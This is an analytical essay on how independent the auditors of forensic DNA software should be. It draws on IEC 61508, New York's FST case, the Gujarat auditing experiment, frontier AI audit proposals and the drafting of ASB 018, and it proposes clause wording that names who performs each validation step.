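Few organisations can afford classical independence for every audit. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, handles this by requiring more independence as the possible harm grows. It covers equipment such as a controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure is too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels, which set how reliably the protection must work, and it requires an assessor to judge whether the system is safe enough. Engineers in this field call that judgement an assessment and use "audit" for a narrower check on whether people followed procedures, as The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains. Both count as audits here.

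A draft of the standard by IEC (1997) sets the assessor's minimum independence by the severity of harm for most phases of a system's life, and by the safety integrity level for the phase in which engineers design and build it. The two scales are separate, but they go up the same ladder:

| Typical harm if the system fails | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
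| Minor injury | 1 | An independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | An independent person or an independent department |
| Several deaths | 3 | An independent department or an independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | An independent organisation |

Where the table gives a choice of assessor, the more independent one is better if the design is new or complex, or if the company has little experience with anything similar. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by Yokogawa, which sells such assessments, describes the same scale of safety levels in the 2010 edition.

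The highest level of independence requires an "independent organisation", but this can be part of the same company if it has separate management and resources, according to a note in the draft that Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* also reproduces. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) emphasises that the higher levels require independence from the development organisation. That reading is fair, but Intertek sells outside assessments, and a company with a truly separate safety division may not need one.

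Related documents use the ladder differently. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), which gives recommendations for computer-controlled mining machinery, highly recommends a third party where a failure could threaten life. Its "third party" can be a separate division of the same company, which would not be a third party in the sense used here. According to *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain* (Nunns), IEC 61511, the version for process industries such as oil and chemicals, is less strict and sets the assessor's independence without regard to the severity of harm or the safety level.

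None of this applies directly to AI. Lundteigen writes in a university course text on functional safety that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety systems, partly because nobody can review a trained model line by line as they would ordinary code. But the principle behind the ladder, that independence should grow with the possible harm, is still useful. A wrong DNA result could send one innocent person to prison, which is roughly comparable to the table's second row. An analyst's miscount usually affects one case, but a fault in the program's code could affect every laboratory that runs that version. On that principle, the code needs a more independent auditor than any one laboratory's analysts do. ASB 018 does not require one, since its drafters left out the independent body that a commenter had requested.

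### Hard cases

The IEEE definition settles some questions about auditors of DNA software, and for others it needs help.

| Auditor | Technical independence from the developer | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant the developer pays | Yes, with its own tools and samples | Only if the developer cannot set the scope or block the report | No |
| A sister laboratory that uses the same product | Partial, because it may share the developer's training and templates | Yes | Yes |
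| A defence expert | Yes | Yes, though a court may limit access and publication | Yes, but one side of the case pays |
| A laboratory that wrote its own software | No | No, unless a separate unit does the audit | No |

A consultant's contract matters more than their character. If the contract lets the developer read the report first and decide whether to release it, customers will mostly see favourable reports, even if every consultant is honest. For example, if ten consultants each test a program and three find serious faults, the developer can release only the other seven reports, which may all be accurate but together mislead customers.

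A sister laboratory does well in the table, but most defence lawyers would object to it, with good reason, because it has past cases to protect, like the laboratories in the pooled STRmix study. The IEEE definition covers who controls the auditor but not what result the auditor wants. PCAST's phrase "no stake in the outcome" covers this. The Navy laboratory that checked the Trident software also had a stake, but the Navy needed a submarine that worked, so its interest favoured finding faults, whereas a crime laboratory's interest favours not finding them.

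Defence experts are independent of both the developer and the laboratory, but they are not neutral. The defence chooses them, and an expert who finds nothing wrong will probably never testify, so the faults they report in court don't show how often such software fails. Readers should judge their findings by whether somebody else can repeat them. This is often possible with source code, because whether a function drops data is a question of fact.

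### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York's OCME is an example of a laboratory that audited its own software. Before it adopted STRmix, it developed and validated a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which it used in more than 1,300 criminal cases. FST did have outside review, and a state panel approved it in 2010. But for more than five years, defence teams asked to examine the source code without success.

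In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, ordered OCME to show the code to the defence in *United States v. Johnson*. The defence expert was Nathaniel Adams, who later co-wrote the study of five laboratory audits by Jin and colleagues. Adams found a function that removed a location from the calculation when the DNA variants seen there together made up at least 97% of those in the population. OCME had added the function after the state approved the program and had not disclosed it to the panel.

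Removing a location is equivalent to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose the other locations together give a ratio of 50 in favour of the suspect having contributed, and the removed location would have given 0.2. The result is 10 (50 × 0.2) with that location and 50 without it, so the program has dropped evidence that favoured the suspect. It could equally drop evidence against a suspect, and someone reading the result might not notice either omission.

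OCME replied that FST was scientifically sound and that the change had not altered the underlying method, as ProPublica reported in *Thousands of Criminal Cases in New York Relied on Disputed DNA Testing Techniques* (2017). A developer could reasonably decide to ignore a location where nearly everyone's DNA would fit, since it usually reveals little. But OCME should have disclosed the decision and measured its effect, because it changed the numbers that juries heard.

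Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues later measured the function's effect in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019). They ran samples from OCME's validation study with and without the function. It affected 104 of the 439 samples, or 23.7%, and skewed the results towards including people whose DNA was not there. Adams was a co-author, so this was not an entirely fresh review. But the samples were OCME's, and Caproni had made the code public in October 2017 after ProPublica asked for it, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

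The state panel's independence did not help, because the panel had approved an earlier version of the program. OCME's tests on mixtures of known composition did not reveal the problem to outsiders either. An outsider had to read the code to find it, which required a court order. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court later noted that FST's sole developer was also its sole user, and called this "an invitation to bias".

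OCME switched to STRmix for new cases in 2017. That separated the developer from the laboratory, but it also put the code under a private supplier's control, so outsiders still need permission or a court order to read it.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

FST had too few outside auditors. Other fields have plenty, but companies choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

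Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. Researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. The researchers chose an auditor at random for each of these plants, which could no longer choose their own, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

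Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

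Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the arrangement was more at fault than the auditors. A code of ethics would probably have achieved much less.

The experiment cannot show which change did the most good, because the plants got all of them together. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of what AI auditing can learn from other fields, cites a trial that matches this one as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common fund pays them. The auditors in Gujarat were more accurate when paid this way, but they also knew that somebody might repeat their work. If a checker repeats each reading with a probability of 20%, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check. Repeat checks may therefore have mattered as much as the source of the money.

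A similar scheme could work for DNA software. Developers would pay into a fund, a state forensic commission would assign auditors by lottery, and a second auditor would rerun a fifth of the test mixtures to check for wrong inclusions and exclusions. The main difficulty is that a lottery needs several qualified auditors.

Raji and colleagues collected evidence from other fields that points the same way:

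- Car owners who can choose their inspection station favour lenient ones, which pushes the stations to compete on leniency.
- In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before.
- Financial auditors did worse work when a client seemed willing to buy other services from them later.

Forcing companies to change auditors is meant to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with them, but the evidence for it is mixed, since a new auditor has to learn the company from the beginning. For complicated software, this could take up a large part of the audit.

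From this evidence, Raji and colleagues conclude that the label "third party" is a poor guide to an auditor's independence. If the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and is barely required to act on the results, they argue that the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one. Their example from AI is HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants. HireVue commissioned an outside audit, controlled its scope and the announcement of its results, and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report.

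An audit can be useful even when the audited company pays for it. In six of the ten third-party schemes that Raji and colleagues tabulate, including those for children's products and company accounts, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Most of these schemes compensate by requiring accreditation and publishing a standard for what the auditor must check, and in finance a public board also inspects the auditors. New York City's rules on audits of hiring tools forbid the auditor to have a financial interest in the developer, but they don't require accreditation, and nobody routinely repeats an auditor's work. An audit that the developer pays for needs several of these protections, and repeat checks are probably the most valuable because they don't depend on anyone's good intentions.

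### Objections to outside audits

An outsider often cannot see the code, the training data or the developer's earlier tests. IEEE lists ways to work around this for software that an organisation did not build. The auditor can run the program on a wide range of inputs, build a small replica and compare the results, interview existing users, or review the developer's own test records. IEEE warns that reviewing those records is not a fully independent analysis, and that outside tests cannot catch an error that leaves no visible trace in the output. FST's missing locations could easily have been such an error. An auditor without the code can still measure how often a program gets known mixtures wrong, but should not certify the code.

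Partial access can also mislead an auditor. Raji and colleagues describe a study of factory audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The audits had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand, according to the study. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor asked for and did not get.

A developer can protect its trade secrets and still let an auditor read its code. A few named people can read it on the developer's premises under a contract that forbids copying, much as Adams read FST's code under a court's protective order. But that order also kept details of the findings from other defendants until Caproni lifted it, although the same program had produced evidence against some of them. A developer has a fair claim to hide how its program works but a much weaker claim to hide that it drops data, so the sensible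 compromise is to keep the code confidential and publish the faults.

The shortage of qualified auditors is the hardest objection to answer quickly. The people who understand DNA software well enough to audit it mostly work for its developers, for the laboratories that use it, or as expert witnesses. AI has a similar shortage. Accrediting auditors and letting several small organisations combine their skills for one audit would help, but slowly. Until such remedies take effect, requiring an outside audit of everything would mainly produce poor audits.

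An outside review can cost less than people expect. Lundteigen estimates that a functional safety assessment takes one or two people a few days to prepare, plus a day or two of interviews on site. But in such a review, the assessors spot-check documents and do not retest the system. Full independent testing costs far more, so it makes sense to focus it where a fault would do the most harm. On the Space Shuttle, one outside contractor concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and looked at other parts only when the programme identified a pressing problem. For DNA software, that would mean testing the code and the hardest mixtures first.

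An auditor who tests a program at a university learns little about the instruments or analysts at the county laboratory that uses it. Safety engineers address this by auditing twice. The 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) recommends a separate, independent assessment of each component in addition to the assessment of the whole system. Sammarco and Fries go further, recommending an assessment for each make and model of mining machine at each mine. The assessor may reuse earlier results but must examine the effect of any changes.

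An outside auditor who visits a laboratory can test how often its analysts miscount contributors. The auditor could bring mixtures in numbered tubes, withhold the list of contributors, and have the analysts treat the mixtures as casework. The analysts would still know they were being tested and might take more care than usual. Mixing the tubes in with real samples over several months would reduce this problem but would take more work.

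An independent auditor can also fail to ask the right question. NIST, which had no product to sell, had tested face recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it measured this only after outside researchers had published an audit called Gender Shades. NIST's tests then showed that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

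### Outside audits of large AI developers

Until recently, the companies that build the most capable AI models decided for themselves whether to let outsiders examine their work. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which will require large developers of such models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

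The federal government has obtained a faster but weaker commitment through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Under the Accord, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, though they don't have to finish an audit by then. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors hired on time may have to wait a month for some of the standards they should check against. The companies are also to hire the auditors themselves, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, and nobody yet knows what safeguards will apply.

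An earlier and more detailed plan, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft, uses them internally and makes decisions about safety. They would look for risks from misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

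Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. An auditor at the lowest level relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while an auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so even a good audit in 2027 will have to take some of the developer's statements on trust.

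The plan deals with most of the problems that Raji and colleagues identified. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The plan is less definite about payment, and calls for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay. Several contributors to the plan work for organisations that evaluate AI models or test products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations could gain business from compulsory audits, which is a reason to make the oversight body independent of the auditors too.

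Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a developer may alter a model within days of the audit. Under such a rule, the state panel's approval of FST would have lapsed when OCME changed the code.

All three of these measures concern the developer, so none would test how a particular hospital, bank or crime laboratory uses the model. Suppose a hospital uses an audited model to summarise patients' notes. The auditor may have confirmed that the developer keeps the model secure and tests it for dangerous behaviour. But the hospital still would not know how often the summaries leave out a drug allergy, which depends on its own notes and its instructions to the model, or whether its doctors would catch the omission by reading the original notes. Hospitals also often buy a tool that a second company has built on such a model, and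 an audit of the model's developer need not cover that company.

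## Whether a standard should name who does the work

Drafters sometimes have good reasons to write a requirement without saying who must carry it out. If a standard requires a test without naming the tester, a police laboratory, a private company and a foreign government can all use it, and each can decide who does the work. The neutrality principle, a rule of the international standards bodies, mainly concerns who checks compliance. It seems to encourage leaving the tester unnamed, but it would not stop ASB 018 from naming who runs the tests.

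### The neutrality principle

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share drafting rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2. The 2021 edition seems to be current, since Japan's standards bodies still refer to it (JISC/JSA, 2026). Under the neutrality principle in Clause 33, a standard must not favour one kind of assessor over another. Clause 33 of the European rules contains the same principle. According to CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment*, drafters must write every document so that "conformity with the specified requirements can be assessed by a manufacturer or supplier", by a user or purchaser, or by an independent body.

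Leaving open who does the work makes good sense for products. Suppose a standard requires a bicycle helmet to survive a drop from two metres. The maker can run the test before selling the helmet, a chain of shops can run it on a sample before buying, and a consumer group can run it afterwards. If the standard accepted only the consumer group's test, a government that was content with makers' own tests could not use it. A law can later specify who must do the assessment, as New York City did for hiring tools and the EU did for high-risk AI.

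Whether the principle also covers who performs a required test depends on what has to conform. CEN counts testing as a way to assess conformity, so the principle can apply to testers. The drop test, for example, assesses whether the helmet conforms. Under ASB 018, however, the laboratory's validation is what has to conform. Running the software on known mixtures is part of that validation, and an assessor checks afterwards that the laboratory did it. Even if the standard named the analysts who must run the software, the laboratory, its customers or an accreditor could still do that check.

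ISO and IEC already write requirements that name who does the work. ISO/IEC 17025, for example, requires a testing laboratory to verify that it can perform a method properly before introducing it.

Their drafting guidance also separates the two questions. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), distinguishes requirements for what is being assessed, methods such as test methods, and rules for the assessment, which may include requirements for the organisations that carry it out. The published edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), keeps these categories and lists neutrality as a separate principle. A requirement that a laboratory's analysts run the software would fall in the first category, and a requirement to bring in an accredited inspector in the third.

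The neutrality principle is a better argument against requiring an independent body to also do the developmental validation of DNA software. That validation tests the product itself, so requiring an outsider comes close to choosing the assessor. Drafters who took neutrality seriously could reasonably leave that choice to a law or a separate certification scheme.

The neutrality principle does not bind the drafters of ASB 018, because the Directives are mandatory only for ISO and IEC committees and the separate drafting document is guidance. The AAFS Standards Board did not mention neutrality in its first-round replies to comments.

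### What flexible wording offers

The concerns behind ASB 018 were more practical. One commenter warned that the developer should not have to validate every type of sample a laboratory might want to test, since one laboratory might stop at three contributors while another went up to six. The board left open who must do any extra developmental validation, so a laboratory with unusual needs can do the work itself, pay the developer to do it, or share the cost with other laboratories.

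Naming an actor can also exclude organisations with a different structure. Two commenters pointed out that not every laboratory has a DNA technical leader. The board kept the title in clause 5 and added "(or equivalent)", which solved the problem. Drafters could do the same for the people who run the tests.

The board's best-known defence of flexibility is that more detail "would be overly proscriptive" (presumably meaning "prescriptive"). It gave this answer to two commenters. One wanted instructions on testing the wrong number of contributors, and the other wanted a list of sample types, including mixtures from relatives and degraded DNA. Neither asked who should run the tests, so the board was not defending its decision to leave that open.

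Detailed standards also go out of date. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards for AI audits can do harm, because a standard written today may be inadequate within a year. It proposes a permanent board to keep audit methods up to date. This is a good reason not to write a particular test into a standard that drafters rarely revise, but a division of labour usually stays valid for longer than a test does. A requirement that the people who report results take part in testing still makes sense after the developer replaces the model.

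A standard that doesn't specify who does the work is adequate only if someone else assigns the duty. A state commission, an accreditor or a contract with the developer could assign it for DNA software. But the FBI's standards specify who approves a validation, not whose staff must run the tests, and a private contract is of little use to a defendant who has never seen it. A judge who hears that a laboratory complied with ASB 018 may assume that the standard settles who should run the tests.

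### The case for naming the actor

Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan warned of this kind of false assurance in *Vacuous Standards* (2020), which criticizes how US forensic standards are developed. In a passage that Jin and colleagues quote, they fear that a court might believe that "conformity to a vacuous standard is indicative of scientific validity". They object that some standards require too little, which is a broader complaint than a failure to name who does the work. A standard could name everyone involved and still be vacuous if it required almost nothing of them.

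Jin and colleagues therefore recommend that drafters specify the actors and their responsibilities, the minimum activities, and the intermediate steps on which other requirements depend. One such step would be writing down what casework the laboratory intends to do, which none of the five published audits did.

This advice allows for differences between laboratories, since a standard could require each one to set a limit on false exclusions before testing but let it choose the figure. Drafters would lose little by adding this requirement, and a laboratory that chose an unreasonable limit would have to justify it.

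Naming who does the work also makes compliance easier to check. Jin and colleagues cite Lam and colleagues, who audited hiring tools under New York City's law and concluded that audit criteria should be "verifiable or observable conditions". An assessor can use the laboratory's records to verify who ran the software, but would find it much harder to verify that a study "considered" the effect of a wrong number of contributors.

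Laboratories may resist because they prefer standards that fit their present practice. Jin and colleagues point out that the four published audits not presented as following ASB 018 could comply anyway, so those laboratories would not have had to change much. They suggest involving people other than the standard's users, such as defence lawyers, to counter laboratories' demand for flexibility.

### How readers supply a missing actor

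Two commenters on ASB 018 wanted it to require that DNA programs be compared with one another, but neither said who should do the comparison. The AAFS Standards Board rejected the idea because it was not the standard's place "to require a facility to acquire multiple programs". The board had evidently assumed that each laboratory would have to do the comparison. If the commenters had proposed that the developer or a university do it once for everybody, that objection would not have applied, though the board might have found another.

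Software requirements are often written in the passive voice, which can leave out who performs an action, so software engineers have studied the effect experimentally. In *On The Impact of Passive Voice Requirements on Domain Modelling*, Femmer, Kučera and Vetrò (2014) gave seven requirements, mostly about property software and car instruments, to one group of students in the passive and to another in the active. For each requirement, the students identified the people and objects involved and drew the connections between them. The researchers recruited 19 students and excluded four, leaving seven in the active group and eight in the passive group.

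Frattini, Fucci and colleagues later recalculated the results in *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024). The p-value in the table is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect.

| What students missed, in total over seven requirements | Mean, active | Mean, passive | Original p-value | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
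| People | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Objects | 1.29 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Connections | 4.14 | 7.88 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The p-values roughly doubled, probably because the first analysis tested only whether passive sentences were worse, while the second tested for a difference in either direction. In both analyses, only the result for connections was statistically significant. Three students in the passive group drew no connections, so a few people may account for much of the difference between the groups on that measure.

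Frattini and colleagues then used a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in the students' skill and in the difficulty of the requirements, and found much weaker effects than the original analysis had suggested. In a later experiment, 25 people from industry and universities worked on four requirements, and passive voice again had only a minor effect. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) draws on three studies and concludes that passive voice makes such diagrams slightly less complete.

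When a requirement omits who does the work, readers can often tell from the surrounding text. Frattini and colleagues describe a study by Krisch and Houdek in which experts judged passive requirements generally unproblematic for this reason. The annex to ASB 018 provides some of this context by identifying the laboratory as the party that performs internal validation.

But the 2014 experiment was a poor test of the effect of leaving people out of a requirement. In six of the seven requirements, the passive version left out no one the active version mentioned. The seventh left out the driver who sets a car's turn signal. According to Femmer and colleagues, students who read the passive version did much worse on that requirement and could not tell that the driver was the main actor. One sentence and 15 students are not much evidence, but that sentence is the closest match to ASB 018.

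The students also had nothing to gain from reading a sentence in a particular way, unlike a developer that wants to show its program complies or a defence lawyer who wants to show that a laboratory did not comply.

Changing the grammar alone would not identify who does the work, because the clauses that open with "internal validation studies shall" are already in the active voice and have a study as their subject.

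US courts have had to interpret statutes that don't name the actor. In *Dean v. United States* (2009), a bank robber's gun went off by accident. The law set a ten-year minimum sentence "if the firearm is discharged", and Dean argued that it applied only to someone who meant to fire. The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two, partly because the passive phrase describes an event without regard to anyone's intent.

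*Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023) concerned a couple who renovated and sold a house as business partners. David Bartenwerfer concealed defects from the buyer, and a court held both partners liable. Kate Bartenwerfer later tried to cancel her debt in bankruptcy because she had not known about the fraud. Bankruptcy law preserves debts for money "obtained by" fraud, without specifying whose. "Passive voice pulls the actor off the stage," Justice Barrett wrote, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Kate Bartenwerfer still owed the money.

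ASB 018 requires studies without saying who must do them, so a developer's lawyer could argue similarly that anyone's studies will do. However, the Court accepted in *Bartenwerfer* that context can narrow the likely actors, and the annex to ASB 018 does so. The bankruptcy law could safely leave the actor out because state law had already settled who owed the debt, whereas no comparable rule settles whose staff must run a laboratory's tests. In any event, neither ruling governs how an accreditor reads a technical standard.

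### Two clauses with named actors

Clause 4.1.3 of ASB 018 covers the main performance tests. A version that followed Jin and colleagues' advice might read:

1. Before testing, the laboratory shall record which kinds of sample it intends to interpret, and what accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision it will accept for each.
2. Laboratory staff shall prepare mixtures of known composition that cover those kinds of sample, and process them on the laboratory's instruments.
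3. Analysts who will report casework shall estimate the number of contributors and run the software, without knowing the composition of the mixtures. The developer may do additional runs, which the laboratory shall report separately.
4. Laboratory staff shall compare the results with the limits from step 1. No one shall judge results that they produced.
5. The technical leader (or equivalent) shall approve the tested version of the software only for the kinds of sample that met the limits.
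6. The laboratory shall state in its report who did each step, including anything the developer did.

The part of clause 4.1.5 on the number of contributors could give the developer a larger role:

1. Laboratory staff shall select mixtures that they prepared under clause 4.1.3, including some with the most contributors that the laboratory intends to interpret.
2. The laboratory shall record how often its analysts' estimates under clause 4.1.3 were too high or too low.
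3. The laboratory or the developer shall run the software on each mixture with the true number of contributors, with one more and, where possible, with one fewer.
4. Laboratory staff who did not do those runs shall calculate the rates of wrong inclusion and exclusion for each number.
5. The technical leader (or equivalent) shall use the results of steps 2 and 4 to set the highest number of contributors that analysts may report.
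6. The laboratory shall state in its report which runs the developer did, and keep the uncorrected output.

The first clause reserves the main runs for the analysts because it is meant to show what happens when they have to decide. The developer can safely do the runs in the second clause because that clause fixes the numbers in advance.

#### A laboratory with three analysts

Even a laboratory with three analysts can keep these roles apart. Suppose it needs 60 mixtures. Each analyst prepares 20, and the other two analyse them without knowing what they contain. The person who prepared a mixture then judges the other two analysts' results. Each analyst analyses 40 mixtures, for a total of 120 analyses. If an analysis takes an hour of an analyst's time, each analyst spends about a week on the work, which is reasonable for evidence about the people who will testify.

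The approval is harder to separate, because the technical leader is probably one of the three analysts and would then be approving a study that includes their own results. The limits set in step 1 would make it harder to excuse a bad result, but a technical leader from another laboratory should also review the comparison. A laboratory with one analyst could not follow the clause, because the analyst would know the contents of the mixture they had just made. Steps 2 and 4 should therefore allow staff from another laboratory to do the work.

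#### A laboratory that built its own software

The wording has a more serious gap when the laboratory is also the developer, as New York's laboratory was when it wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool. The programmers are laboratory staff, so they could prepare the mixtures and judge the results. If they also reported casework, they could run the software too. The report would have to disclose this, but the programmers would still have tested their own work.

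The clauses should therefore define the developer as anyone who helped design or write the software, regardless of who employs them. Those people should not prepare the mixtures, make the analysts' estimates or judge the results. If the technical leader supervised the programming, someone from outside should approve the software.

Even then, the clauses might not have exposed the function that made New York's program drop some DNA locations. Limiting approval to the tested version would have helped only if the laboratory had treated the added function as a new version, so someone independent still needs to read the code.

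### The revision of ASB 018 and the planned ASTM practice

The AAFS board has begun a revision in which it could specify who does the work. According to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025), the formal notice appeared on 12 September 2025. The planned standard will set requirements for how forensic DNA testing laboratories validate the software, and how they develop and verify the protocol for using it in casework. Under that scope, the board could assign tests to a laboratory's analysts. A standard for laboratories is less suited to imposing duties on developers, but it could forbid a laboratory to use software whose developer had not disclosed certain results.

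There is no sign yet of a public draft that assigns these roles. NIST's February *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2026) mentions one DNA document open for comment but does not name it. On 26 June, ASB (2026) listed six drafts open for comment, and ASB 018 was not among them.

The best time to propose that the revision name the actors is the first round of public comment, because in later rounds ASB accepts comments only on text that has changed since the previous round. The board has dismissed a comment for lacking specifics, so it would help to submit replacement wording. ASB was also recruiting members for its drafting groups until 27 July 2026, which gave defence lawyers and independent scientists another way to take part.

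The same ambiguity could recur in a related standard. In November 2025 the board gave notice of a revision of ASB 038, which covers internal validation of all forensic DNA methods. The notice describes validation "within a forensic DNA laboratory", which again specifies where the work is done but not whose staff must do it.

ASTM International, another standards organisation, is planning a practice on governing AI in forensic science (WK96121). The notice of 5 September 2025, which NIST reproduces, lists "roles" and "accountability" among the practice's subjects and describes minimum criteria for forensic organisations that write their own governance documents. ASTM might therefore require each laboratory to assign the roles without deciding who should fill them. That would be an improvement if laboratories had to publish their choices, because a court could then see whether the developer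 had done the testing.

The February bulletin lists two ASTM drafts open for comment, one on trace evidence and one on facial and iris identification, but does not mention the AI practice. The notice also does not specify whether DNA interpretation software would count as AI. If ASTM defines AI as systems that learn from data, a laboratory could argue that the practice does not cover a program built on an explicit statistical model, much as New York employers can decide that the city's law does not cover their hiring tools.
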